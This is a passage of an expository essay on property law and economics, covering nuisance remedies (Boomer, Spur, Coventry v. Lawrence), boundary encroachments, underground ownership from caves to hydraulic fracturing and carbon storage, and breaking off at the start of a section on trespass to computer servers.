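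Two answers to each question make four combinations, and American courts have used all of them. In *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper Co.* (1913), a pulp mill that had cost more than a million dollars polluted a stream running past a farm. The farmer lost only about $100 a year, but New York's highest court upheld an injunction against the mill. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), the same court let a cement company pay its neighbours instead. The Oregon racetrack kept its floodlights and owed the drive-in cinema nothing, so if the cinema wanted better shielding, it would have had to offer to pay for it. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court closed a cattle feedlot but made the developer who had sued pay for the closure.

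| Who has the right | The other side needs consent | The other side can pay a court's price |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | The business stops unless the neighbour agrees (*Whalen*) | The business continues and pays damages (*Boomer*) |
| The business | The business continues unless the neighbour buys it out (the Oregon floodlights) | The business stops and the neighbour pays for its losses (*Spur*) |

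A factory that wins its case gets less than a neighbour who wins an injunction. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, points out that the factory has only the freedom to run its furnace. It has no right to have its smoke reach the house next door, so it cannot complain if the wind changes or the neighbour keeps the smoke out. The neighbour with an injunction can have the state shut the furnace down. Coase was right that either decision may hurt someone, but luck or a closed window can reduce the harm from smoke, and neither helps a factory that has to close.

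### Boomer v. Atlantic Cement

Atlantic Cement began production near Albany, New York, in about September 1962. The plant had cost more than $40 million and had the best dust-control equipment available, but its dust and blasting still made life unpleasant for the neighbours. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1967), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, found the company liable. Judge Herzberg valued the lost use of eight properties at a total of $535 a month. In case the parties wanted to settle for good, he also calculated the permanent damage at $185,000. The Kinley family's land, which had lost half its value, accounted for $70,000 of this.

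Herzberg refused an injunction because of the company's investment and the taxes it paid towards local schools. The neighbours could sue again for further losses, but they could not stop the dust. The refusal departed from *Whalen*, which entitled neighbours who suffered substantial damage to an injunction, however much that cost the polluter.

By the time the case reached the Court of Appeals, Atlantic had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. None of the judges wanted to close the plant at once. One option was to order it to close in 18 months unless Atlantic had solved the dust problem. Judge Bergan, for the majority, thought this would achieve little, because a solution depended on research by the whole cement industry, which Atlantic did not control. If no solution appeared, the company would ask for more time, and a judge would find it hard to close one plant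 for failing to do what no other plant could. The threat of closure would also put pressure on the company to pay whatever the neighbours asked.

The majority instead granted an injunction that would end once Atlantic paid permanent damages. Atlantic would thereby buy a lasting right to burden the neighbours' land, much like the government's flight easement in *Causby*, which Bergan cited. Neither the neighbours nor later buyers of their land could sue over the same nuisance again. Bergan added that courts were not equipped to make air-pollution policy as a by-product of a private lawsuit, and that public health agencies could still act.

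Judge Jasen dissented and would have given the company the 18 months. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" for a fee, and thought Atlantic would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. He also argued that New York's constitution lets government take property only for public use, but Atlantic was acquiring a permanent right over its neighbours' land for private profit. Atlantic had known the neighbours were there when it started production, and the dust was a danger to many people who had not sued.

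Bergan had answered that the risk of paying permanent damages would itself encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. That is plausible for a company still planning a plant. But Jasen was right about a plant that has already paid, because cleaner air for these neighbours would no longer save it any money. Yearly damages would have kept giving the company a financial reason to pollute less, but they would have required repeated lawsuits.

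The $185,000 was also not final. Atlantic had settled all but three of the cases by April 1971, but the Kinleys went back to court for a new valuation. In *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1973), the New York Appellate Division upheld $140,000 for permanent damage, twice the earlier figure, and another $35,000 for the years before the first trial. In 1967 the trial judge had estimated that the plant cut the land's value by 50%, from $140,000 to $70,000. The new valuation put the fall at 53%, from $265,000 to $125,000. The award for permanent damage doubled mainly because the court valued the land at a later date, which had little to do with how much dust the Kinleys had to put up with.

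### The developer who won and had to pay

The feedlot in *Spur* opened in 1956 in farming country west of Phoenix. In 1959 the developer Del Webb began planning Sun City, a retirement town, on nearby farmland that cost less than land closer to the city. Spur bought the feedlot in 1960 and expanded it from 35 acres to 114, with room for 30,000 cattle. The town grew towards the feedlot until flies and smell made many of Webb's lots hard to sell.

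If Webb had been the only one to suffer, the Arizona Supreme Court would have ruled against it for "coming to the nuisance", that is, moving next to a problem and then complaining about it. But Sun City already had residents, and the court thought they should not have to live with the flies. It therefore ordered Spur to stop and Webb to pay Spur's reasonable costs of moving or shutting down. The judges did not think this was harsh, because Webb had profited from low rural land prices and its development had forced Spur to leave. They limited this remedy to developers who foreseeably bring a new population into a farming area.

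The solution was unusually practical because one company could pay on behalf of thousands of residents. Without Webb, somebody would have had to collect the money from the residents, who would each gain from the closure whether or not they contributed. Compensating whoever came first can also encourage waste. Spur did much of its building after Webb had started planning the town, and a feedlot owner who expects a buyout has less reason to avoid expanding in a town's path.

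### When the price is wrong, and when one neighbour refuses

Suppose a factory gains 100 from running and its neighbours lose 120, so it would be better overall for the factory to stop. If a court refuses an injunction and assesses the loss at only 80, perhaps because sleepless nights are hard to value, the factory pays 80, keeps 20 and continues to run. The neighbours are left 40 worse off, and the two sides together lose 20. Under an injunction the factory stops, since it would pay at most 100 for permission and the neighbours would want at least 120.

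With the figures reversed, the factory gains 120 and ten neighbours lose 10 each. If the court again sets damages at 80, the factory pays and continues. This is the better result overall, although the neighbours are left 20 short. Under an injunction, the factory needs all ten to agree. Nine accept 11 each, which costs 99 and leaves 21. The tenth greatly overestimates what the factory is worth and demands 30, so the factory closes and the two sides together lose a gain of 20.

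A court's estimate does not have to be exact to lead to the right use of the land. In the first case any figure above 100 would have stopped the factory, and in the second any figure below 120 would have let it run. A rough estimate is good enough when one side has far more at stake. If every neighbour's damages in *Boomer* had doubled, as the Kinleys' did, the total would have been $370,000, and Atlantic would surely still have paid. The $45 million overstates what Atlantic would have lost by closing, because it had already spent the money. A more serious problem with the $185,000 was that it covered only the people who had sued.

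### Twenty cases without a bargain

Further bargaining could correct both failures. In the first case, the factory has only 20 left after paying damages, while the neighbours have 40 in uncompensated losses. If the neighbours paid the factory 30 to stop, both sides would be better off.

Farnsworth (1999), in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, studied twenty nuisance cases that were litigated to judgment. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained afterward, and whether they would have if the other side had won. The parties had not bargained in any of the cases, and none of the lawyers thought the opposite result would have changed that. They said the parties disliked each other too much or did not think of their rights as something to sell.

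Twenty cases is a small sample, and the lawyers could only guess what would have happened if the courts had ruled differently. If judges had happened to give the right in every case to whoever valued it more, there would have been nothing to bargain about. People who fight a neighbour to judgment are also probably angrier than most. Others may look up earlier rulings and make a deal before anyone sues, and Farnsworth concedes that nobody has studied them in the same way. But he notes that Coase's own examples included neighbours who had fought nuisance cases to judgment. He also thinks companies with a lot of money at stake, as in patent disputes, may be readier to bargain.

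A defender of the theorem can reply that hatred is another transaction cost. As with the Jacques' refusal to sell, that explanation reconciles the theorem with the lack of a deal, but a judge cannot use it to predict when parties will reach one.

Other evidence also suggests that people do not bargain as Coase assumed. John Donohue examined an Illinois programme that offered a $500 bonus when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months. Officials randomly assigned the workers to two groups, and offered the bonus to the worker in one group and to the employer in the other. Workers claimed it far more often than employers did, although in theory it should make little difference who gets the money, because the two can agree to share it. In laboratory experiments, people routinely demand more to give up a mug or a chocolate bar than they would have paid to get it, so whoever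 is given a right by a court may keep it even if nobody is angry. Robert Ellickson's fieldwork among Californian ranchers also contradicted Coase's account of how neighbours deal with stray cattle.

A judge in a nuisance case should therefore assume that the order will probably be final. This makes the choice of remedy more important but doesn't show which one is better. On Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning, hostility is a reason to prefer damages, even if there is only one neighbour on each side. But a defendant could then gain by behaving so badly that the neighbour refused to talk. Farnsworth leaves open whether hatred is a good reason to deny someone an injunction.

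Few judges seem to approach cases this way in any event. Farnsworth informally surveyed 70 American judges and found three who could state the Coase theorem accurately and none who thought it had ever influenced a decision.

### The case for damages and the case for consent

In a 1996 article, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued for liability rules on grounds that do not depend on bargaining. A judge choosing between closing a factory and leaving it alone needs to know which side has more at stake. A judge who awards damages needs only to estimate the harm. The factory's owner knows how much the factory earns, and will keep it running only if it earns more than the damages.

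For example, suppose factories of a certain kind do 100 of harm on average. Half gain 150 from running and half gain 50, but courts cannot tell which are which. If courts close them all, there is no gain or harm. If courts let them all run, the average gain of 100 cancels out the harm. But if courts make each factory that runs pay damages of 100, they can get an average net benefit of 25 per factory without knowing any factory's profits, because those that gain 50 will close and those that gain 150 will continue.

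The argument can hold even if some estimates are wrong, as Sherwin explains, but it does assume that courts do not consistently set damages too low. Kaplow and Shavell also limited their conclusion, finding neither kind of rule better in general when bargaining is difficult but still possible. They thought property rules were probably better at stopping people from taking physical things. If anyone could take a car by paying a fixed price below what it was worth to its owner, the owner would have to pay off every stranger who wanted it.

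Smith (2004) notes in *Property and Property Rules* that courts do roughly the opposite of what most economists recommend, treating consent as the norm and a court-set price as the exception. He thinks this makes sense given the cost of finding out what things are worth. An asset with a 75% chance of being worth $100 and a 25% chance of being worth $40 has an expected value of $85, and a court that uses $85 will be right on average. But judges often don't know the possible values or their probabilities, or even which cases are similar enough to average.

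Court-set prices are also open to abuse, because takers can choose what to take. Suppose half the plots in a district are worth 140 to their owners and half are worth 60. A court cannot tell them apart, so it charges 100 for any plot. A developer could make 130 from each of the better plots and 50 from each of the worse ones, so it takes only the better plots. After paying 100, it gains 30 on each, while the owner loses 40. The court's price is right for the average plot but too low for every plot the developer takes. If the developer needed consent, it would take none, since every plot is worth more to its owner than to the developer.

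Smith adds that owners who cannot rely on the courts to keep people out will spend money protecting themselves. A property rule also means that courts don't need to find out how owners use their land, just as a clear boundary means that strangers don't need to.

Both sides would let the Jacques refuse the mobile home, and they differ mainly about pollution. Smith's argument about abuse is weaker there, since a cement company has little control over whose land the dust reaches. But it can still choose to build in a poor district, where damages based on market value will be lowest. Smith thinks scholars have praised *Boomer* and *Spur* too much, and that the presumption in favour of injunctions should be stronger.

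### From Shelfer to Coventry v. Lawrence

English judges worried about court-set prices long before economists did. An Act of 1858 let them award damages instead of an injunction. In *Shelfer v. City of London Electric Lighting Co.* (1895), an electricity company whose engines had shaken and damaged a pub asked them to do so. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction, and Lord Justice Lindley warned against letting a wrong continue just because the wrongdoer could afford to pay for it.

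In the same case, Lord Justice A. L. Smith suggested that a court could award damages instead of an injunction if four conditions were met: the injury was small, it could be estimated in money, a small payment would be adequate compensation, and an injunction would be oppressive to the defendant. Later judges often treated this suggestion as a strict test. The cement plant in *Boomer* would have failed that test and been shut down, because losing half a property's value is not a small injury.

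An injunction can limit an activity without banning it. In *Kennaway v. Thompson* (1981), a woman lived beside a lake where a club raced motorboats. The trial judge awarded her £15,000 for future noise. The Court of Appeal replaced this award with an injunction that limited the number of racing days and the noise of the boats at other times. Such an order gives each side part of what it wants, but a judge has to decide how many races a neighbour should tolerate.

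The UK Supreme Court relaxed the *Shelfer* test in *Coventry v. Lawrence* (2014). The claimants had bought a bungalow in Suffolk near a speedway stadium and a motocross track, and the court held that the noise was a nuisance. Lord Neuberger said that courts should not apply the four conditions mechanically. An injunction is still the normal remedy, and the defendant has to show why damages would be better. But a judge may refuse an injunction even if some of the conditions are not met, and may consider the public interest, including whether the planning authorities had approved the activity.

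The other judges disagreed about how far to go. Lord Sumption thought *Shelfer* was out of date and saw much to be said for damages as the ordinary remedy in nuisance. Lord Mance stressed that money may not make up for losing the peaceful enjoyment of one's home. Lord Neuberger also raised the possibility that damages could reflect what the defendant gains by avoiding an injunction, which would reduce the temptation to cross first and pay later.

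Sherwin's argument shows a drawback of giving judges more flexibility. A property rule has most of its effect before anyone goes to court, because people who expect an injunction will ask permission first. If they cannot predict whether a judge will grant one, they may go ahead without asking. Sherwin thinks that reliable property rules are rarer than economists assume, because judges have so much discretion over remedies. *Shelfer* may have been too strict, but under it a factory owner could guess whether a court would grant an injunction.

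### Buildings over the line

A misplaced building is an extreme case, because moving a wall a few inches can cost more than the land beneath it is worth. In *Pile v. Pedrick* (1895), a surveying mistake left a factory's foundation stones sticking out an inch and three-eighths into the neighbouring plot below ground. The factory's owners could have cut the stones back from the neighbour's side, but the neighbour would not let them in. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ordered them to remove the wall.

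Most American courts now compare the hardship to each side. In *Christensen v. Tucker* (1952), a California court set out three conditions for letting an encroachment stay. The builder must have acted innocently, the owner must not suffer irreparable injury, and the cost of removal must be greatly out of proportion to the harm of leaving the structure. If the encroachment stays, the owner receives damages. In *Golden Press v. Rylands* (1951), the Colorado Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let a building stay although its underground footings crossed the boundary by a few inches.

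Requiring innocence addresses much of Smith's worry about abuse, because a builder who made an honest mistake did not choose the neighbour's land in the hope that a court would undervalue it. The builder also has very little bargaining power once the wall is up, since the neighbour can demand almost as much as demolition would cost. Before construction, the builder could have changed the plans or bought the strip at an ordinary price. Someone who knowingly builds over a boundary has chosen to give up that chance, and courts usually order removal whatever the cost.

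Needing the land is not enough to limit its owner to payment either. In *Goulding v. Cook* (1996), a Massachusetts couple needed a septic system for their house and put it on a small triangle of land that turned out to belong to their neighbours. A lower court let them keep it in return for a payment. The state's highest court reversed, calling the arrangement "private eminent domain", after the government's power to take land for public use. The neighbours were entitled to have the system removed, although the couple probably had more to lose.

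## Who owns what moves underground?

The neighbours in *Pile v. Pedrick* could find the factory's foundation stones by digging. At greater depths, finding out whether something has crossed a boundary can cost more than the crossing is worth, and is sometimes impossible. Courts have kept far more of the old maxim's rule about the depths than of its rule about the sky, but oil, gas and injected fluids are hard cases for it because they move.

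### The Great Onyx Cave

In about 1916 L. P. Edwards discovered a cave in Kentucky, three miles from Mammoth Cave. The entrance was on his family's land. He named it the Great Onyx Cave, widened its paths, advertised it along the roads and built a hotel. In April 1928 a neighbour, F. P. Lee, sued because he believed that part of the cave ran under his own land. Lee could not check, since the only way in was through Edwards's entrance. The trial judge, N. P. Sims, ordered surveyors to enter and measure the cave, and Edwards asked Kentucky's highest court to stop him.

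The court refused to block the survey. In *Edwards et al. v. Sims, Judge* (1929), Commissioner Stanley applied the maxim and held that whatever lies between the surface and the centre of the earth belongs to the owner of the surface. A survey would intrude on Edwards's property before anyone had proved that he had done wrong, but courts had often ordered inspections of mines when a neighbour had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and Stanley saw no difference in principle between a mine and a cave.

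Judge Logan dissented because he thought landowners own only what they can use for their profit or pleasure, and that a cave should belong to whoever owns the entrance and has explored it. Lee could do nothing with a part of the cave he could not reach, while Edwards might lose a business he had spent years building. The Ninth Circuit adopted much the same idea for the air in *Hinman* a few years later. The idea has the same weakness underground, because it gives the space to whoever gets there first and leaves the owner above with no say.

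The survey showed that Lee was right. According to the Court of Appeals of Kentucky's *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), 2,048.60 of the 6,449.88 feet of cave that Edwards showed to the public lay under Lee's land, about 360 feet down. The court awarded Lee's side a third of the net profits from showing the cave, because a deliberate trespasser should not profit from the wrong. It rejected Edwards's argument that Lee had lost nothing and should get only nominal damages. The court checked the fraction against both the footage and the attractions, and found that 12 of the 31 sights Edwards advertised were on Lee's side. By the court's figures, a third of the net profits from 1925 to mid-1930 came to about $23,600 before interest.

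Kentucky's legislature has addressed detection more directly for mines. Under a section of its 2009 code, reproduced in Justia's *Rights of adjoining owners*, people with an interest in land next to a mine may send in surveyors once a month, at their own expense, to check whether the miners have crossed the boundary.

### Three wells under the Oxted Estate

A company called Bocardo owned the Oxted Estate in Surrey, which sits above the highest point of an underground oil field, the point from which drillers can recover the most oil. From a site outside the estate, an oil company drilled three slanting wells that entered Bocardo's ground about 800, 950 and 1,300 feet down. Two ended beneath the estate at 2,800 and 2,900 feet and extracted oil. The third crossed a corner of the estate and carried water down to push the oil along. The steel-lined wells were about a foot wide or less and did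 no harm at the surface. Bocardo did not find out about them until July 2006.

Parliament had given all the oil in Great Britain to the Crown in 1934, and Star Energy, which had taken over the wells, held a Crown licence to extract it, so the dispute was only about the rock the wells passed through. In the UK Supreme Court's *Star Energy Weald Basin Limited and another v Bocardo SA* (2010), all five judges held that the wells were a trespass. Star's lawyers argued for the approach in *Bernstein*, under which owners control only as much space as they need to enjoy the land. Lord Hope replied that the rock below, unlike airspace, had not become a public highway. He thought that "anything that can be touched or worked must be taken to belong to someone", and that the surface owner was the only plausible candidate.

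He accepted that ownership must stop somewhere, since heat and pressure eventually make it absurd to say anyone owns the rock. But a place where people were already drilling for oil was nowhere near that point. On this view, the boundary has no fixed depth, and it will presumably move down as drills improve.

The trial judge awarded Bocardo 9% of the revenue from the oil, which came to £621,180 for the relevant period, plus 9% of future revenue. Maitland Chambers' *Star v Bocardo (2009)* points out that Bocardo would have received more than the Crown, which owned the oil. The Court of Appeal reduced the award to £1,000 for both past and future, and the Supreme Court upheld that figure by three votes to two.

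Bocardo's lawyers had compared their client to someone who owns the key to a treasure chest but not the treasure. The majority answered that Parliament had already taken away the value of controlling access, because Star could have asked a court for an underground right of way if Bocardo had refused permission. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the price would then have depended on Bocardo's loss, not Star's gain, and Bocardo was losing nothing. Lord Hope and Lord Clarke disagreed because they thought the land's location made it valuable, whoever held the licence. Lord Hope would have considered awarding 9% of the extra oil that came from drilling into the highest point.

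Lee got a third of the profits and Bocardo got only £1,000, although neither had lost any use of the land. The difference makes sense because Lee owned part of what the tourists were paying to see, and Edwards had no legal power to make him share it. Still, such a small award gives others little reason to ask permission first. Bocardo's land was protected by something close to a liability rule with a price near zero.

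In *Part 6 Energy* of the Infrastructure Act 2015, Parliament then gave everyone the right to use land at least 300 metres below the surface to extract petroleum or deep geothermal energy without the landowner's permission. The Act lets ministers require payments to landowners but does not set the amount. Three hundred metres is 984 feet, close to the 1,000 feet that the American scholar John Sprankling had suggested in 2008 as a limit on private ownership. The Act would not have fully protected Star, because two of its three wells entered the estate at depths of less than 300 metres. A driller relying on the Act has to stay outside the neighbour's boundary until the well is at least 300 metres deep.

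### From a fox to a gas well

Rock stays in place, so a surveyor can say whose rock a well passes through. But oil and gas flow towards the low pressure that a well creates, so a landowner who drills near a boundary will draw in some of the neighbour's gas even if the well stays on their own side.

American judges dealt with this by borrowing from the law of hunting. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across unowned land on Long Island when Jesse Pierson killed it and carried it away. New York's Supreme Court held that the fox was Pierson's, because a hunter owns a wild animal only after catching it or wounding it so badly that it cannot escape. The majority wanted a test clear enough to prevent quarrels. A dissenting judge thought that people would stop hunting foxes if a stranger could take the animal at the end of the chase.

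In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied this reasoning to gas. The court wrote that if a neighbour drills on their own land and your gas comes into their well, "it is no longer yours, but his" (quoted in K&L Gates, *Capturing It if You Can*, 2020). Lawyers call this the rule of capture. In *Briggs v. Southwestern Energy* (2020), Chief Justice Saylor quotes a later Pennsylvania opinion, under which an owner who is losing gas can do nothing except "go and do likewise."

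Under the rule, courts didn't have to trace gas through rock that nobody could see. It also seemed fair, since every owner above a reservoir had the same freedom to drill. But it gave them all a reason to drill too many wells. Suppose two owners share a reservoir worth $1 million, and each has one well, which cost $100,000. They split the gas and make $400,000 each. A second well costs another $100,000 and takes $200,000 worth of gas from the neighbour's share, so if only one owner drills one, that owner makes $500,000 and the neighbour makes $200,000. If both do, each makes $300,000. Each owner therefore makes more by drilling a second well, whatever the neighbour does, but when both drill one, they both make less than if neither had.

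Real fields were worse than this, because pumping too fast wastes the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface and leaves some of the oil stranded underground. In August 1931 the governor of Texas sent the National Guard to shut down wells in the East Texas field, where frantic drilling had also made the price of oil collapse.

Legislatures and regulators kept the rule of capture but limited the race to drill. Spacing rules keep wells apart and away from boundaries. In Texas the standard distances are 467 feet from a property line and 1,200 feet from another well on the same tract. Regulators can also cap how much each well produces. Pooling combines several tracts into one unit and divides the proceeds, usually by acreage, so an owner's share doesn't depend on whose land the gas came from. These measures reflect the idea of correlative rights, which entitle each owner above a shared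 reservoir to a fair chance at a share of it, though not to any particular molecules.

### Cracks two miles down

In a conventional reservoir, gas flows to a well through connected gaps in the rock. Shale and some sandstones are so dense that hardly any gas reaches the well unless the driller first breaks the rock. *Coastal Oil & Gas Corp. v. Garza Energy Trust* (FindLaw) describes how hydraulic fracturing does this. Pumps force fluid down the well at high pressure until the rock cracks. The cracks spread in opposite directions from the well, following natural lines of weakness. The driller then pumps in a slurry containing small grains of sand, ceramic or bauxite, called proppants, which lodge in the cracks and keep them open when the fluid drains away. Gas then flows along the cracks to the well.

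Engineers distinguish three lengths of a hydraulic fracture. The fluid travels furthest, sometimes 3,000 feet from the well. The sand that props the crack open stops a little short of that, and the crack improves the flow of gas over a still shorter distance. Engineers can estimate all three lengths in advance but cannot measure them directly, and they have almost no control over the fracture's direction. Instruments can detect the faint tremors of breaking rock, which give a rough map of where it moved but don't show where the sand ended up or which cracks are carrying gas.

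In *Garza*, the gas lay more than 11,600 feet beneath Hidalgo County, Texas. The Salinas family and others owned the minerals under a tract called Share 13 and had leased them to Coastal for a royalty. Coastal also owned the minerals under the neighbouring Share 12, where it owed no royalty. In 1996 it drilled a well in the corner of Share 12, exactly 467 feet from two boundaries. The spot was too close to one of Coastal's producing wells, so Coastal shut that well down to comply with the spacing rule. It then designed a fracture to reach more than 1,000 feet, although no part of the nearby boundary was more than 660 feet away.

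Both sides agreed that fluid and proppants had crossed into Share 13, but they disagreed about whether the useful part of the cracks had also crossed. The owners' expert thought 25% to 35% of the well's gas came from Share 13 and estimated the loss at $388,000 to $544,000. Coastal's expert thought the fracturing had drained nothing. The jury believed the owners, and the trial judge allowed them $543,776 for the lost gas. The jury also awarded $10 million in punitive damages for Coastal's conduct as a whole.

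On 29 August 2008 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the trespass award. *Is a Frac a Trespass?* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2008) reports a vote of six to three. Justice Hecht, writing for the majority, did not decide whether the fracture was a trespass. The owners had leased their minerals, so they did not possess them and had to prove an actual loss. The only loss they claimed was the gas, which under the rule of capture belonged to Coastal once it reached a lawful well.

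Hecht gave four reasons not to make an exception for fracturing. Owners can protect themselves by drilling, pooling or suing an operator who fails to protect their lease. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, is better placed than a jury to set limits. Courts are poorly equipped to value gas that moved beneath miles of rock. Nobody in the industry wanted a change, including the royalty owners' associations that had written to the court.

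The court still treated a slanting well as unlawful if it ended under someone else's land. Hecht explained that drilling another well would not stop the slanting one from taking the owner's gas, and that there is no doubt whose gas it takes. Justice Johnson, dissenting, answered that a crack full of sand does much the same job as a slanting pipe. He also thought the majority had assumed its conclusion, because the rule of capture covers only gas obtained lawfully, and the court therefore had to decide whether the fracture was lawful before applying the rule. Under the majority's approach, an operator could in effect extend its lease by fracturing past the edge, and would have less reason to offer small owners a lease at all.

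Johnson was right about the logic. Hecht's practical points are stronger, but some fit this case poorly. The owners could not drill, because they had leased that right to the company that was draining their gas. Suing worked up to a point, since Coastal drilled eight wells on Share 13 in the fourteen months after they sued. And although the lost gas was hard to measure, it was clear that something had crossed the line.

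Justice Willett agreed with the result but wanted to hold that fracturing across a boundary is never a trespass. He relied on a 1962 Texas case in which water injected to push out oil had spread under a neighbour's land, and the court had weighed the interests of society and the industry against the neighbour's. His approach would have moved this area of law from the strict rule of trespass to a weighing of interests much more like nuisance.

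### The Briggs family's eleven acres

In *Stone v. Chesapeake Appalachia* (2013), a federal judge in West Virginia refused to follow *Garza*, which he thought let operators steal from small landowners. He held that fracturing under a neighbour's land without permission could be a trespass. He vacated the ruling less than four months later, after the parties settled, so it has no binding force.

Adam Briggs and three relatives owned about eleven acres in Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, above the Marcellus Shale. Southwestern Energy had once leased the land but did not renew. It leased land on three sides of the property and produced gas there by fracturing. The family sued for trespass in 2015. The trial court ruled for Southwestern under the rule of capture, but in 2018 an appeals court decided that the rule might not protect a company whose fractures crossed the boundary.

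The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2020. The appeals court had reasoned in part that the flow of shale gas is artificial, because the gas moves only when drillers break the rock. Saylor rejected the distinction, because pumps are artificial too and the rule of capture had covered them since 1900. A company that fractures only its own rock may keep whatever gas flows in, but the rule does not protect a company that sends fluid or proppants into the neighbour's rock. Pennsylvania therefore sided with landowners on the question that Texas had avoided.

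The Briggs family's complaint said that Southwestern was taking gas from under their land and called this a trespass, but did not say that anything had physically entered the land. When the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Musmanno (2020), in *Briggs, A. v. Southwestern Energy Production Co*, wrote that the court had to rule for Southwestern. The family sued again in federal court and this time alleged that proppants had crossed the property line in 2013. Vorys, a law firm, reports that the judge dismissed all claims up to December 2020 because of the first lawsuit. The later claims also failed, because of the time limit and a lack of evidence that any trespass was continuing.

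In *Briggs v. Southwestern Energy*, the Briggs family's expert reported that one of the company's wells came within 63 feet of their land and that fractures could extend about 371 feet from it. The family had also sent the company written questions about distances, but the trial judge ended the case without making it answer them. Justice Dougherty (2020) wanted to send the case back so that the family could get those answers. He did not think that uncertainty about what happens underground should excuse the people who had pumped the fluid in. He also noted that companies routinely divide royalties among landowners, so somebody must be able to estimate the shares. This argument is weakened by the fact that companies can divide royalties by acreage without knowing where the gas came from.

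### Who bears the cost of not knowing?

The family in *Briggs* had a legal right they could not enforce, because the evidence was underground and in the company's files. Lee had faced the same obstacle, and the Kentucky judges removed it by ordering a survey before anyone had proved a trespass. Since no surveyor can enter a fracture, a judge can instead order a company to hand over its designs, pumping records and tremor maps. The outcome in *Briggs* depended at least as much on that procedural decision as on the definition of trespass.

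Poor detection also weakens damages as a deterrent. Suppose that crossing a boundary gains a driller $200,000 and costs the neighbour $300,000, but the neighbour can prove only one crossing in ten. A driller who owes only compensation expects to pay $30,000 and will go ahead. A court would have to award $3 million for each proven crossing to make the expected payment match the harm. Punitive damages could in principle do this, but they are hard to justify against a company that tried to stay on its own side and could not steer the crack. Johnson, who wanted to keep trespass claims available, suggested ruling out punitive damages for fracturing.

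Regulators avoid the difficulty by controlling things they can measure. An inspector can measure 467 feet from a fence to a wellhead, and drillers survey a well's path while drilling. Texas regulates both strictly but does not regulate the cracks. But a measurable substitute for the real boundary is easy to exploit, as Coastal did by drilling as close to Share 13 as the rule allowed. Operators can also abuse pooling. Coastal put two Share 13 wells into an 80-acre unit and added about seven acres of its own from Share 12, which cut the family's share of the gas to about 91%. The Texas Supreme Court found enough evidence that Coastal had done this in bad faith, though it ordered a new trial for other reasons.

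### Waste and carbon dioxide

The rule of capture covers extraction. When a company injects waste underground, a neighbour can hardly "go and do likewise" as a remedy, because injecting more waste would not remove what is already there.

BP Chemicals injected refining by-products deep underground at its plant in Lima, Ohio, and neighbours claimed that the waste had spread beneath their land. In *Chance v. BP Chemicals* (1996), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that owners' rights below ground, like their rights in the air, are not absolute, and that owners must show physical damage or interference with their use of the land. Lord Hope criticized this test in *Bocardo* because he thought it would cause great uncertainty and treated a question about ownership as one about harm. The test also gives the owner of unused rock little protection, since waste rarely interferes with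 a use that has not begun.

The Texas Supreme Court has ruled twice in a dispute over injected wastewater without deciding whether wastewater that spreads deep underground can be a trespass. FPL Farming grew rice in Liberty County, next to a site where Environmental Processing Systems injected wastewater about 8,000 feet down. When the case first reached the court, Justice Debra Lehrmann asked whether injected wastewater was different from fracturing. One of the lawyers said it was, because *Garza* depended on the special rules of the oil and gas industry, according to the transcript published by Texas Courts. The court held in 2011 that a state permit does not protect an operator from a trespass claim. In 2015 it held that the landowner has to prove the lack of consent, and it restored a jury verdict for the operator on that ground.

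Carbon storage makes the question more pressing. Companies inject carbon dioxide into porous rock, where it is meant to stay permanently, and it can spread for miles. They need landowners to provide pore space, the tiny gaps between grains of rock. Even an owner with no oil or gas may now have pore space to rent.

In *Myers-Woodward v. Underground Services Markham* (2025), the Texas Supreme Court held that the owner of the surface owns the caverns left by salt mining. The company that owned the salt had dissolved some of it and wanted to store oil and gas from elsewhere in the resulting caverns. The court reasoned that owning a mineral does not include owning the space left after its removal. Judge Logan would probably have sided with the salt company, since it had made the space and the surface owner had no use for it. The ruling strengthens surface owners' claim to be paid for carbon storage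 in Texas, but it concerned two owners of the same tract, so it does not settle what happens when injected gas drifts under neighboring land.

Some legislatures have adapted pooling to storage. In North Dakota the surface owner owns the pore space, and a storage company needs the consent of the owners of at least 60% of it. The state can then include the remaining pore space in return for compensation. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court struck down the main parts of a law that let oil and gas operators use pore space without paying. Illinois set its threshold at 75% in 2024, and in 2025 it banned carbon storage that passes through or beneath the Mahomet Aquifer, a source of drinking water for much of central Illinois.

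These schemes work well for owners inside the area on the company's map, who get paid without having to prove that any gas reached them. An owner just outside it is in much the same position as the Briggs family and would have to show that the gas went further than the company predicted. The evidence should be easier to get, though, because federal rules require storage companies to track the gas and report where it goes.

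## Can someone trespass on a computer?

Proving that gas or wastewater has crossed a boundary two miles underground can be impossible. A computer's owner can usually prove that a message arrived, because a server (a computer that answers requests from other computers) can log every message it receives. But most of these messages do no harm, so courts have had to decide whether sending an unwanted one is a legal wrong.

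Lawyers class a server as a chattel, or movable property, rather than land, even if it fills a warehouse. Its owner can sue for trespass to chattels, which means intentional interference with another's movable property. Under the second Restatement of Torts, someone who meddles with a chattel is liable only if they take it away, impair its condition, quality or value, deprive the possessor of its use for a substantial time, or harm the possessor or something else in which the possessor has a legal interest. In one of the Restatement's examples, a child who climbs on a neighbour's large dog and pulls its ears without hurting it is not liable.

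The Jacques won $100,000 over a harmless trip across their field. If Steenberg's crew had leaned on the Jacques' tractor instead, the couple would probably have won nothing. The Restatement explains this by saying that an owner's right to use reasonable force against even harmless meddling protects chattels well enough. An owner can lift a child off a dog or lock a tractor in a barn, but can't lock away a field. The owner of a server can likewise block unwanted messages, but in most of the cases below the owner tried that and the sender found a way round the block.

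### What a request for a web page does

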